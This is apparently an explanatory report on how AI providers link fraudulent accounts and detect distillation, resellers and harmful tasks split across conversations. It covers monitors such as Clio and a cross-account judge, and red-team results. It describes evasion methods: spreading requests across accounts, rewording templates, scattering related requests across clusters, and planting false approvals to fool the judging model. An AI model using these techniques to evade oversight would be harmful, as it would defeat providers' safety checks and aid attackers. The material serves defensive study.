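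| Evidence | Share of accounts with the feature | Weight | Running total | Odds of a common operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | −7 | 1 to 10 million |
| Same network address | 1 in 50 | +1.7 | −5.3 | 1 to 200,000 |
| Same prompt template | 1 in 10,000 | +4 | −1.3 | 1 to 20 |
| Same payment detail | 1 in a million | +6 | +4.7 | 50,000 to 1 |

If two accounts share an address and a template that only one account in 10,000 uses, the odds are still 20 to 1 against a common operator because there are so many pairs of accounts. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. At the starting odds, about 5 million of those pairs have a common operator, roughly the number in a single campaign with 3,200 accounts. About 100 million other pairs would share an address and template by chance.

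The shared card is decisive, because only about 100 of those 100 million unrelated pairs would also share one. The card would not be enough on its own, since −7 + 6 = −1, or odds of 10 to 1 against a single operator.

The formula log(1/p) applies only if an operator's accounts always share the feature, which careful operators avoid. Suppose an operator uses so many virtual cards that only 1 in 100 pairs of its accounts shares one. Then m is 0.01, and a matching card adds 4 points instead of 6. Most of the operator's pairs have different cards, so different cards should barely count against a link. If the provider wrongly assumed that 95% of such pairs share a card, every pair with different cards would lose 1.3 points, making the operator's accounts harder to link.

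The share p also has to describe unrelated accounts. Suppose 1,000 innocent accounts out of ten million use a template, which gives it a weight of 4. If a campaign uses the same template on another 25,000 accounts and the provider includes them in p, the template appears in one account in 385 and its weight drops to 2.6. A provider can avoid this by measuring p on traffic from before the campaign.

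Very rare features cause a different problem. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the example of "Siohban", a misspelling of Siobhan. Two records with this spelling look like a strong match, but two clerks may have made the same typing mistake. Splink therefore lets users set a minimum frequency, which limits how much a match on any name can count. A provider could do the same for device identifiers, because a bug in an app might give a few unrelated phones the same odd value. It would not want the same limit on card numbers, because a minimum of 1 in 1,000, the figure in Splink's example, would reduce the payment detail's weight from 6 to 3.

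### When features come as a package

Adding the weights is correct only if the features are independent among unrelated accounts. In Splink's example, the full name Mohammed Khan is relatively common although neither part occurs often in the data, so scoring the two parts separately would overstate the evidence from a full-name match.

Features of AI accounts often occur together too. In the example above, three device details could replace the payment detail: a language setting, a browser version and a screen size. Each appears on 1 in 100 accounts, so each adds 2, and together they add 6. The total is again 4.7, or 50,000 to 1.

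If all three details come from the standard laptop of one very large employer, the same 1% of accounts has all of them, so together they are worth 2 instead of 6. The total falls to 0.7, or about 5 to 1. If the employer's training department also wrote the prompt template, everyone who uses the template has the laptop, so the device details add nothing and the total returns to −1.3. A provider that counted the three details separately would have been almost certain that one operator ran both accounts, when they probably belonged to two colleagues.

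The remedy is to score the package as one feature. Splink does this by comparing full names, and a provider can count how many accounts have the whole combination of laptop details and template. This gets harder with more features, because there are far more combinations than single features and most are too rare to count reliably. A simpler precaution is to use only the strongest weight from each group of related features, such as those that describe the device. This discards some evidence but makes false links less likely.

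### From fake Likes to AI accounts

Social networks faced a similar problem more than a decade ago, when spammers used groups of accounts to inflate the number of Likes on Facebook Pages. Nobody could tell from a single Like whether it was genuine. But Facebook's security made it hard to control many accounts, so spammers had to reuse the same ones across many Pages.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) exploited this weakness by searching for groups of at least n users who had all Liked the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short period. The period could differ from Page to Page, so the system would still find a group that Liked one Page on Monday and another on Thursday. A looser version also included users who had joined in most but not all of the Likes.

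A company can't set a very low limit on how often one person may click Like, because some honest people click a lot. But it can set a much stricter limit on how often the same group may act together, because honest people rarely do this. Beutel and colleagues call this effect "multi-user rate limiting".

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to other actions, such as logging in, uploading photos and following people on Instagram. Its system, SynchroTrap, counts two actions as matching if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and have the same network address or the same target. The similarity of two accounts is the share of their actions that match. If each account performs ten actions and eight match, there are twelve different actions between them, and the similarity is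 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap groups similar accounts and flags groups above a certain size.

Comparing only accounts that share an address or a target also keeps the number of comparisons manageable, because Facebook could not compare every pair of its users. In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and judged that more than 99% of the flagged accounts were malicious. Precision this high is possible when groups are large and clearly act in unison, but it doesn't measure how many smaller or slower groups the system missed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can try to avoid detection by spreading out their actions, although this limits how much they can do.

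Later methods target less obvious operators. *FraudTrap* (2018) looks for groups that coordinate only loosely and disguise themselves with ordinary activity. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) builds the graph from any kind of behaviour that accounts share, and presents five case studies. This approach is probably the easiest to adapt to AI accounts, because it does not depend on Likes or any other particular action.

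To find fake Likes, Facebook connected accounts that Liked the same Page. An AI request has no such target, so a provider adapting this method needs a substitute, such as a prompt template, a narrow task or an unusual set of tools. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attempt to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models using more than 100,000 prompts. One instruction told Gemini to keep the language of its thinking consistent with the user's. A provider could connect every account that sends an instruction like this.

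Operators can vary the wording, however. The studio behind the fake dating apps knew that app stores look for near-identical apps, so it gave parts of the code different names in each of more than 20 versions. A language model could easily reword a prompt template thousands of times. To link those accounts, the provider would have to accept approximate matches, which are weaker evidence. When two values are similar but not identical, Splink uses the frequency of the more common one, which keeps the match's weight down, and users can reduce it further.

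### The February 2026 campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 700 per account. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used for each company but did not publish the underlying records.

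| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

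Some of this evidence connects accounts to one another, and some identifies the company behind them. The shared payment methods suggest that one operator ran the DeepSeek accounts, but they don't identify it. Anthropic thinks the operator was spreading requests evenly across accounts to get more done and avoid detection. But software that does this makes the accounts act in sync, which CopyCatch and SynchroTrap were built to detect.

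The staff profiles are evidence of who operates the accounts. To stop a campaign, a provider only needs to know which accounts belong together, but it needs the operator's name to complain to a government, as Anthropic did, or to recognise the same company when it returns with new accounts.

Moonshot was harder to detect as a single operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types, across several routes to Claude. An account with a cloud host and a personal subscription share few features to compare. A match with a company's product plans is weaker evidence than a match in metadata, since many AI companies work on similar capabilities at similar times, so it is useful mainly for checking a conclusion based on other evidence. Anthropic also had help from industry partners who had seen the same operators on their own platforms, though it doesn't specify for which campaigns.

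### Alibaba's two pools of accounts

The largest known campaign came next. Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June. In September, Anthropic published a much higher count of over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

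The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together. The daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges in the first count to about 1.6 million in the second. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba after writing to the senators. A campaign's measured size depends on how many of its accounts the provider has found.

The traffic per account shows why limits on individual accounts are not enough. The table also includes three other campaigns from Anthropic's September report.

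| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | Just under 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | About 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | Under 6 |

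These averages are accurate only if all the accounts were active throughout and, for Zhipu, the 273 accounts carried all the counted exchanges. Accounts that Anthropic banned early would pull the average down, so the busiest probably sent much more. Even 860 exchanges a day is about one every 100 seconds around the clock. That would be strange for a person typing into a chat window, but a busy customer-service application or programming agent could easily reach it. A limit low enough to stop Alibaba's accounts would also have stopped many honest businesses.

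The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum use, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest. These signs could expose an operator that uses each account heavily, as Alibaba seems to have done at its peak. They would help little against traffic spread across accounts as thinly as Moonshot's.

Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. These precautions remove many of the features a provider would normally use to link accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

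A provider therefore has to recognise an operator after its accounts, addresses and cards have all changed. The best clue is often in the requests themselves. Alibaba's software added the same fixed prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba needed the reasoning in a consistent format to turn it into training data, so it had a reason to keep the prompt when it changed accounts. Anthropic does not explain how it connected the two pools, but the fixed prompt would have been an obvious thing to check first.

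Recognising an operator that has moved on from a pilot is much like linking its accounts, except that another company may hold the prompts from the pilot.

Anthropic says it attributes the campaign to Alibaba with high confidence, but its September report gives less evidence for this than Anthropic gave for the three companies in February. The US agencies also accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude, though they may have relied partly on Anthropic's data. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who blames American anxiety about losing technological dominance and notes that distillation is common in the industry, but neither argument addresses who controlled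 the accounts.

### One reseller, many customers

A false merge occurs when a provider treats unrelated people as one operator. Resellers make this mistake easy because they put many customers behind the same accounts, cards and addresses.

The account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application was one of these. Its link to a banned account farm correctly suggested that a reseller ran it, but more than a dozen unrelated customers used the account, and only one of them was drafting the application. The customers may not have known that the farm existed.

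Treating the account as one person could cause two opposite errors. A reviewer who found the grant application might suspect every other customer of virology work. An automated system that scored the account as a whole might miss the application among the other customers' messages.

A network of 20,000 accounts, such as the one that mixed distillation with other customers' requests, contains about 200 million pairs. A shared payment detail might correctly show that one reseller pays for both accounts in a pair, even though two strangers use them. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributed everything in those accounts to Alibaba would overstate Alibaba's campaign and understate DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's.

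One mistaken connection can also merge two separate groups. SynchroTrap uses single-linkage clustering, which merges two groups if one account in the first is similar enough to one account in the second. Suppose two operators have 1,000 accounts each and also buy access through the same reseller. If the provider connects one account from each group because both used the reseller's address, it ends up with a single group of 2,000. Requiring several independent connections before merging groups would prevent this, but it would sometimes leave one operator's accounts in two groups.

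Such mistakes are likely to become more common as the trade in pooled accounts grows. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a professional market whose services register accounts automatically, switch between them to get around usage limits, and use free trials to keep costs down. Accounts with the same technical features will therefore often have the same supplier but different users.

A provider can address this by building two graphs. One connects accounts through payment cards, addresses and sign-up details to show who controls the accounts. The other connects conversations through their templates, tasks, languages and tools to show which ones probably come from the same user. In the orthopoxvirus case, the account graph would lead to the reseller, and the conversation graph could separate the virologist from the other customers. If the virologist later appeared in a different reseller's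 account, the conversation graph might also connect the two.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. The two graphs support different decisions. The account graph may be enough to act against a reseller, because reselling breaks the rules regardless of who the customers are. Accusing a customer of dangerous research requires evidence from that customer's own conversations.

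The conversation graph is harder to build than the account graph. Two customers may be indistinguishable because both ask for ordinary Python code in English. Hou and colleagues found that some relay software rewrites the conversation history, so the provider may even get the boundaries between conversations wrong. The provider also needs the text, which it won't have if the reseller's traffic is covered by zero data retention.

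## Finding one task spread over many conversations

To find conversations that serve the same task, a provider has to compare their meaning as well as their wording, because two people can ask for the same thing in different words. Software usually compares meaning by turning each text into numbers.

### Embeddings and clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A single number in the list means little by itself. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this made-up example uses two.

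| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "Write a login form for my website" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "Build a sign-in page" | (0.6, 0.8) |
| "Suggest a name for my cat" | (−0.6, 0.8) |

To compare two texts, the software multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together, and adds the results. The login form and the sign-in page score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, although the two requests share no important words. The login form and the cat score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The lists are scaled so that a text compared with itself scores 1.

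Clustering groups texts that have similar embeddings. In a common method called k-means, an analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the software starts with k points as centres. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

This works well when many accounts do the same thing, because the embeddings of their requests are close together. But the parts of a split task can be different programming jobs, like the login form and the email-sending code in the phishing example, and their embeddings may be far apart. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the semantic gap.

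### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that clustered AI conversations. Anthropic built it to learn how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. It works in four steps.

1. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by describing the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio computes an embedding of each summary and groups the summaries with k-means.
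3. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings that an analyst can browse.

To protect privacy, Clio normally hides groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model also removes any group whose description still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

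For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, since a handful of accounts may be just what the investigators are looking for. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a group back to its accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of abuse that Clio found this way:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and coordinated.
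- Many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed them because they were coordinated, and says it does not generally ban people for one conversation of this kind.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Some of these operators varied their text enough to evade a search for matching phrases, so comparing meanings was an improvement. But the first two cases involved many accounts doing the same thing, and the third stood out for its volume of traffic. Clio would probably have put the parts of a split task in separate groups, such as web development and email programming, among thousands of innocent requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare behaviour and may miss misuse spread over requests to different models. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group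 alone.

Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises summaries of many interactions. Anthropic says this helps it detect harms that add up across interactions, such as click farms, which produce fake clicks in bulk. The model has a list of harms to look for, but it can also flag clearly harmful use not on the list.

In a trial, three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the resulting categories revealed breaches of Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic passes such findings to its safeguards team. The trial also showed that a badly worded question to the summarising model can produce misleading categories. The researchers had difficulty spotting these errors because they could not read the conversations. Safety staff can spot them more easily because they can open the conversations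 behind a suspicious group.

Researchers disagree about how well the published summaries protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak personal medical details from artificial chats despite its layers of protection. Auditors hired for Anthropic's trial could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately cover their kind of attack.

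### The November 2025 espionage case

Clio examines conversations after they happen, which can be too late. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the espionage operation that a program had split into small tasks. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which broke into a handful of its roughly 30 targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work.

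The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, which kept them undetected long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days mapping the full operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It used Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

Brown and colleagues present this as a case of misuse that Anthropic found by piecing together separate sessions. That describes the ten-day investigation better than the original discovery. Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human could. A slower operator with the same plan might not have triggered detection, and investigators would then have had no reason to piece sessions together.

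Slower operators may also be more common now. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### A monitor that works as requests arrive

Brown and colleagues wanted to connect related requests quickly enough to refuse the next one. Their monitor therefore compares each new request only with the centres of existing clusters. If a million past transcripts form 5,000 clusters, that takes 5,000 comparisons, rather than the million needed to check every transcript. Regrouping all the traffic each time would be too slow, because a million transcripts form about 500 billion pairs.

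Some of the same researchers had already proposed monitors that remember a user's earlier requests, in Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Those monitors followed one user at a time, so an operator could escape them by changing accounts. The new monitor groups requests from all users:

1. A single-conversation monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
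2. The system computes an embedding of the request and the conversation so far.
3. It finds the cluster with the nearest centre and adds the request to it, which moves the centre slightly. If no centre is near enough, the request starts a new cluster. The system merges clusters that repeatedly attract the same requests.
4. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, with exact copies removed.
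5. The system calls a second model in two situations: when the new request is very suspicious but not quite enough to refuse outright, or when the cluster has accumulated enough evidence. For the latter, several earlier requests must each score above a minimum, and the highest scores must add up to more than a set total.
6. The second model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

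Removing copies in step 4 stops one repeated message from filling the list. *Magnet* tested a different monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages without removing copies. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, that monitor's recall fell from 59% to 43%.

Suppose the monitor calls the second model if at least three earlier requests scored above 0.4 and the top three scores add up to more than 1.4. Suppose also that three accounts have already asked an AI agent for help with the computers of Hartwell Freight, a fictional company.

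| Account | Request | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| A | List the servers that Hartwell Freight has on the internet | 0.45 |
| B | Check which of these saved Hartwell passwords still work | 0.55 |
| C | Find the Hartwell database that holds customer records | 0.50 |

A fourth account, D, asks the agent to compress a folder of Hartwell invoices and copy it to an outside address. The single-conversation monitor scores this request only 0.35, because system administrators make such backups every day. The request's embedding is close to the centre of the cluster containing the other three requests, partly because all four concern the same company.

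Three earlier requests have scores above 0.4, which add up to 1.50, so the system calls the second model. The requests from the four accounts together look like data theft to that model, so it refuses the fourth. The first three have already gone through, because there was too little evidence to refuse them when they arrived.

The refusal could still be a mistake. If Hartwell had hired a security company to test its systems, four of the security company's employees might have sent the same requests. Brown and colleagues instruct the second model not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security testing, and to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. These instructions help with ordinary security questions, but the text alone may not show whether Hartwell gave permission.

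This design can't fully cover customers with zero data retention. For other customers, a provider could keep one set of clusters for all its models. It could then compare requests to its strongest model with requests to its cheapest, which might catch someone who tries a task on the cheapest model first. Brown and colleagues did not test this, since they sent every part of their attacks to the same model.

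### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 split hacking tasks hidden among ordinary transcripts of coding agents and web assistants. The attacks again used gpt-oss-120b as the supervisor and gpt-5.2 to carry out the parts, and the monitors saw only the conversations with gpt-5.2. Both the new monitor and the single-conversation monitor used gpt-4.1-mini as the judge, so the new one had no advantage from a better model.

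There were either 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. The researchers ran the test five times with different samples of benign traffic.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (recall) | Benign conversations with a refusal (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
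| 100 | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

When both monitors had a false positive rate of 1.47%, the cross-account monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the campaigns than the other monitor, but it still missed about a third of them. To catch 85% of the campaigns, it interrupted fewer than half as many innocent conversations as the other monitor did. The researchers say that this advantage narrows when benign traffic becomes very large, which matters because real providers handle far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

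The single-conversation monitor's 55% is also well above the 20% it achieved in the researchers' first comparison of attacks. The two tests were set up differently, so it is fairest to compare monitors within the same test.

Recall is measured per campaign in these results, while the false positive rate is measured per conversation. One refusal is enough to catch a campaign, so the monitor has more chances to catch a campaign with more conversations. If a campaign has five conversations and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of refusing something in each, it will catch the campaign 67% of the time, even though it lets through four out of five harmful conversations on average.

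Counting by conversation also makes the burden on innocent users look small. If 1.47% of conversations were wrongly refused at random, a developer who has 50 conversations a month would have a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal that month. Wrongful refusals probably aren't random, so people who do legitimate security work would get many of them and others might get none.

In the researchers' example of 27,200 benign conversations, a 1.47% rate means about 400 wrongful interruptions. Catching 65.8% of 50 campaigns means catching about 33. Real traffic would have many more wrongful interruptions for each campaign caught. It might also include more authorised hacking than the coding and web transcripts in the test, which would make innocent use harder to distinguish from attacks.

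The researchers also counted how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, the 99th percentile (the slow end of the range) was 25.4 steps for the cross-account monitor and 37.2 for the other. They base their claim that the cross-account monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier on these figures. But they set the detection time of each missed campaign to its full length, and the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns in this comparison, while the other caught 68.3%. Some of the apparent speed gain may therefore come from missing fewer campaigns.

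Even 25 steps may be enough to do serious damage. The monitor is more useful against a long operation, where early steps provide evidence for stopping later ones, than against someone who needs only two or three answers.

The system rarely called the second model, so the response time for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of the single-conversation monitor, and most users would not notice a delay.

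### Two months of testing by attackers

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally could not. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again.

They showed that different file names or vocabulary could place related requests in neighbouring clusters, leaving no cluster with enough evidence for the system to call the second model. The repaired system assigns each request to a set of related clusters instead of relying on one.

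The other weakness was that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms about innocent users. The researchers now remove duplicates, rank the stored requests by suspicion and show the second model only the top few. A borderline request can still count against later users if it is among the most suspicious in its cluster.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safeguards within a single conversation. The testers tended to reuse a trick with small changes, even after switching user IDs. The monitor flagged more of their harmful requests as related activity built up in other sessions. More text within the same conversation also helped, but stopped helping after a certain amount.

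This may be the most encouraging result for detecting pilots, because someone still developing a method is likely to try many versions of it. The lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 trial requests did this, but each request used a different technique, so the requests might not all have fallen into the same cluster.

Some testers planted false approvals in their messages to persuade the second model that a request was safe. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. The second model has instructions to treat everything it reads as evidence and never as a command, but the 116 missed sessions show that these instructions do not always work. The testers attacked several versions of the monitor, so the figure does not measure the final one.

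### When the parts have little in common

The Hartwell requests were easy to group because they named the same company. Two other monitors try to connect parts that look unrelated.

*Magnet* records what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components a particular kind of attack needs. A model then reads the answers Claude or another assistant gave in each session and marks which components they supplied. The phishing example, simplified to four components, might look like this.

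| | Login form | Email template | Email-sending code | Hosting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Session 2 | – | – | Yes | – |
| Session 3 | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Inventory | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

The user now has three of the four components, and the system raises an alert if that share is above the chosen threshold. This works even if the sessions' embeddings aren't similar. Asking for a second login form adds nothing to the inventory, and unrelated conversations don't remove anything from it.

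On 336 test cases, *Magnet* reached 75.0% recall, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A third monitor, which judged the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions together, reached 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. The inventory added only three percentage points.

An inventory that keeps entries indefinitely could be unfair to busy customers. A web design company, for example, may legitimately obtain every component in the table within a month. *Magnet* also finds only attacks that the experts have already broken down into components, and assumes that each attacker uses one account. A provider could combine the inventories of accounts that share a payment card or other strong evidence of a common operator. But if it wrongly combined the accounts of a reseller's customers, it could mistake several innocent people's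 work for a phishing kit.

Sun and colleagues instead ignore account information. They trained an embedding model on harmful tasks that other models had split into innocent-looking requests. The training gives the parts of one harmful task more similar embeddings, even when their subjects differ. They check the result with a second, unmodified embedding model so that people are not flagged merely for asking about related topics.

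In tests on harmful aims that were not in the training data, their system had a recall above 76% and a false positive rate below 0.2%. The low false positive rate is promising, but the data differ too much from those of Brown and colleagues for a direct comparison. The same three models split the tasks for both training and testing, so an operator who divided a task in an unfamiliar way might be harder to detect.

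### Accounts that nobody can link

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a provider cannot link accounts, it cannot tell from the requests alone whether one person is combining the answers or several strangers are using them separately.

The most direct remedy is better evidence of who controls the accounts, such as a shared payment detail. A reputation built over months of ordinary use could also help. Privacy-preserving credentials would let people prove they have a verified identity without revealing it to the provider. The provider could then limit how many accounts each person opens.

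Making new accounts expensive or slow to create would also help, provided that operators could not automate around it, as they try to do with text-message verification. A deposit or a waiting period might be more effective, but it would also put off honest customers.

A provider can also limit what people may do with the answers. For example, it could require proof of permission before its agent tests a company's servers for weaknesses. In the Hartwell example, this would stop a thief even if the provider never linked the four accounts, and it would protect a genuine security team from a wrongful refusal. It works only while the agent carries out the task under the provider's control, since a user can take code the agent has written and run it elsewhere.

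Reliable information about what happened afterwards would be another independent source of evidence. If Hartwell reported a break-in and gave the time and the commands used, the provider could search its records for matching requests. The report would come too late to protect Hartwell, but it could help the provider recognise the operator's next target.

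## Measuring unusual use and setting the alarm

After linking accounts and conversations, a provider has to decide whether their activity is unusual enough to review. It needs a baseline, which describes normal use statistically, and a threshold, which sets how far activity can differ from the baseline before raising an alert.

### Building a baseline

Seven hundred requests in an hour could come from a shop's chatbot during a sale or from an operator's script. The number is informative only when compared with counts from similar accounts, meaning the same type of customer in the same region, using the same model at the same hour of the week.

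*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to one host in the year to April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC). Input and output lengths also differed greatly between models. Requests to MiniMax-M2.5, which customers used heavily for programming, had long inputs and short answers, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to write long answers. A baseline built from one of these models' traffic would make ordinary users of the other look unusual.

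The average was about 19,400 requests per user, but few users were close to it. Most sent relatively few requests to a handful of models, while a small number sent many requests to a wide range of models. Nixon and colleagues think these heavy users may be automated applications, proxies or agents. A reseller's account would look much the same, so a provider should compare heavy accounts with one another rather than with the average customer.

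A baseline from one company may not suit another. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests on a different platform and found that request volume had no pronounced daily rhythm because the platform's customers were spread around the world.

Bursts are normal for some customers. *ServeGen* (2025) describes role-play traffic that stayed steady all day and general-purpose traffic that was bursty for two days in a row, probably because programs were submitting requests in batches. According to *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a batch job can send thousands or millions of requests at once. If a provider used one baseline for chat users and batch jobs, it would raise alerts about the batch jobs and might overlook a chat account that had started to behave like a program.

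Baselines also go out of date. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, inputs became longer and answers shorter. A product launch can change traffic within hours, and many honest customers will switch to a new model as quickly as any distillation operator. For the first weeks after a launch, a provider can compare each account with similar accounts on the same days instead of with its own past. An account that has tripled its use is not unusual if similar customers have done the same.

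### Scoring one account

The standard score, or z-score, is the observed value minus the expected value, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far values typically are from their average.

Suppose accounts of a certain type average 400 requests an hour, and one of them sends 700. If requests arrived independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would be the square root of 400, or 20, and the score would be 300/20 = 15. That would be extraordinary. But real requests come in clumps, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues model the counts with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is

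average + average²/r,

where a smaller r means more clumping. With r = 16 the variance is 400 + 10,000 = 10,400, the standard deviation is about 102, and the score falls from 15 to 2.9. The account is busy, but not astonishingly so.

Misuse can distort the baseline. Suppose a comparison group has 90 honest accounts, which average 400 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 100, and ten campaign accounts, which send 1,000 an hour each. Measured against the honest accounts, each campaign account is 6 standard deviations above the average. If the provider includes all 100 accounts in the baseline, the average rises to 460 and the standard deviation to about 203, so each campaign account is only 2.7 standard deviations above the average.

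A provider can reduce this problem by using the median and a similarly robust measure of spread, since a few extreme accounts barely affect either. It can also remove banned accounts from past data and wait some weeks before adding recent traffic to the baseline, so that investigators have time to find misuse in it. Waiting makes the baseline slower to adapt to changes in legitimate use, which is another reason to compare accounts with similar ones on the same day.

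### Detecting slow changes

An operator who increases use gradually can stay below a daily threshold. A running-total test called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, can detect this by adding up small excesses:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's score − k, or zero if the result is negative.

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The test raises an alert when the total passes a limit h. In this made-up example, k is 0.5 and h is 5.

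| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

No single day scores above 2, so even a very low daily threshold of 2 would not set off an alarm, but the total passes 5 on day 8. With these settings, the test takes about ten days on average to detect a lasting increase of one standard deviation.

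The baseline has to stay fixed while the test runs. If it follows the account's recent use, each day's score drops back towards zero and the total never builds up. For the same reason, a match-fixer who raised stakes gradually could avoid detection by the betting model of Winkelmann and colleagues.

An account whose behaviour has not changed will raise a false alert about once every 930 days, if its daily scores are independent and normally distributed. At that rate, a provider running the test on a million accounts would get more than 1,000 false alerts a day.

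A test on one account cannot practically detect very small changes. With k = 0.5, an increase of 0.2 standard deviations usually adds nothing to the total. The provider could lower k to 0.1 and raise h to keep the same rate of false alerts, but the test would then take more than three months on average to detect the change, and many campaigns would be over by then.

### Adding up weak signs across accounts

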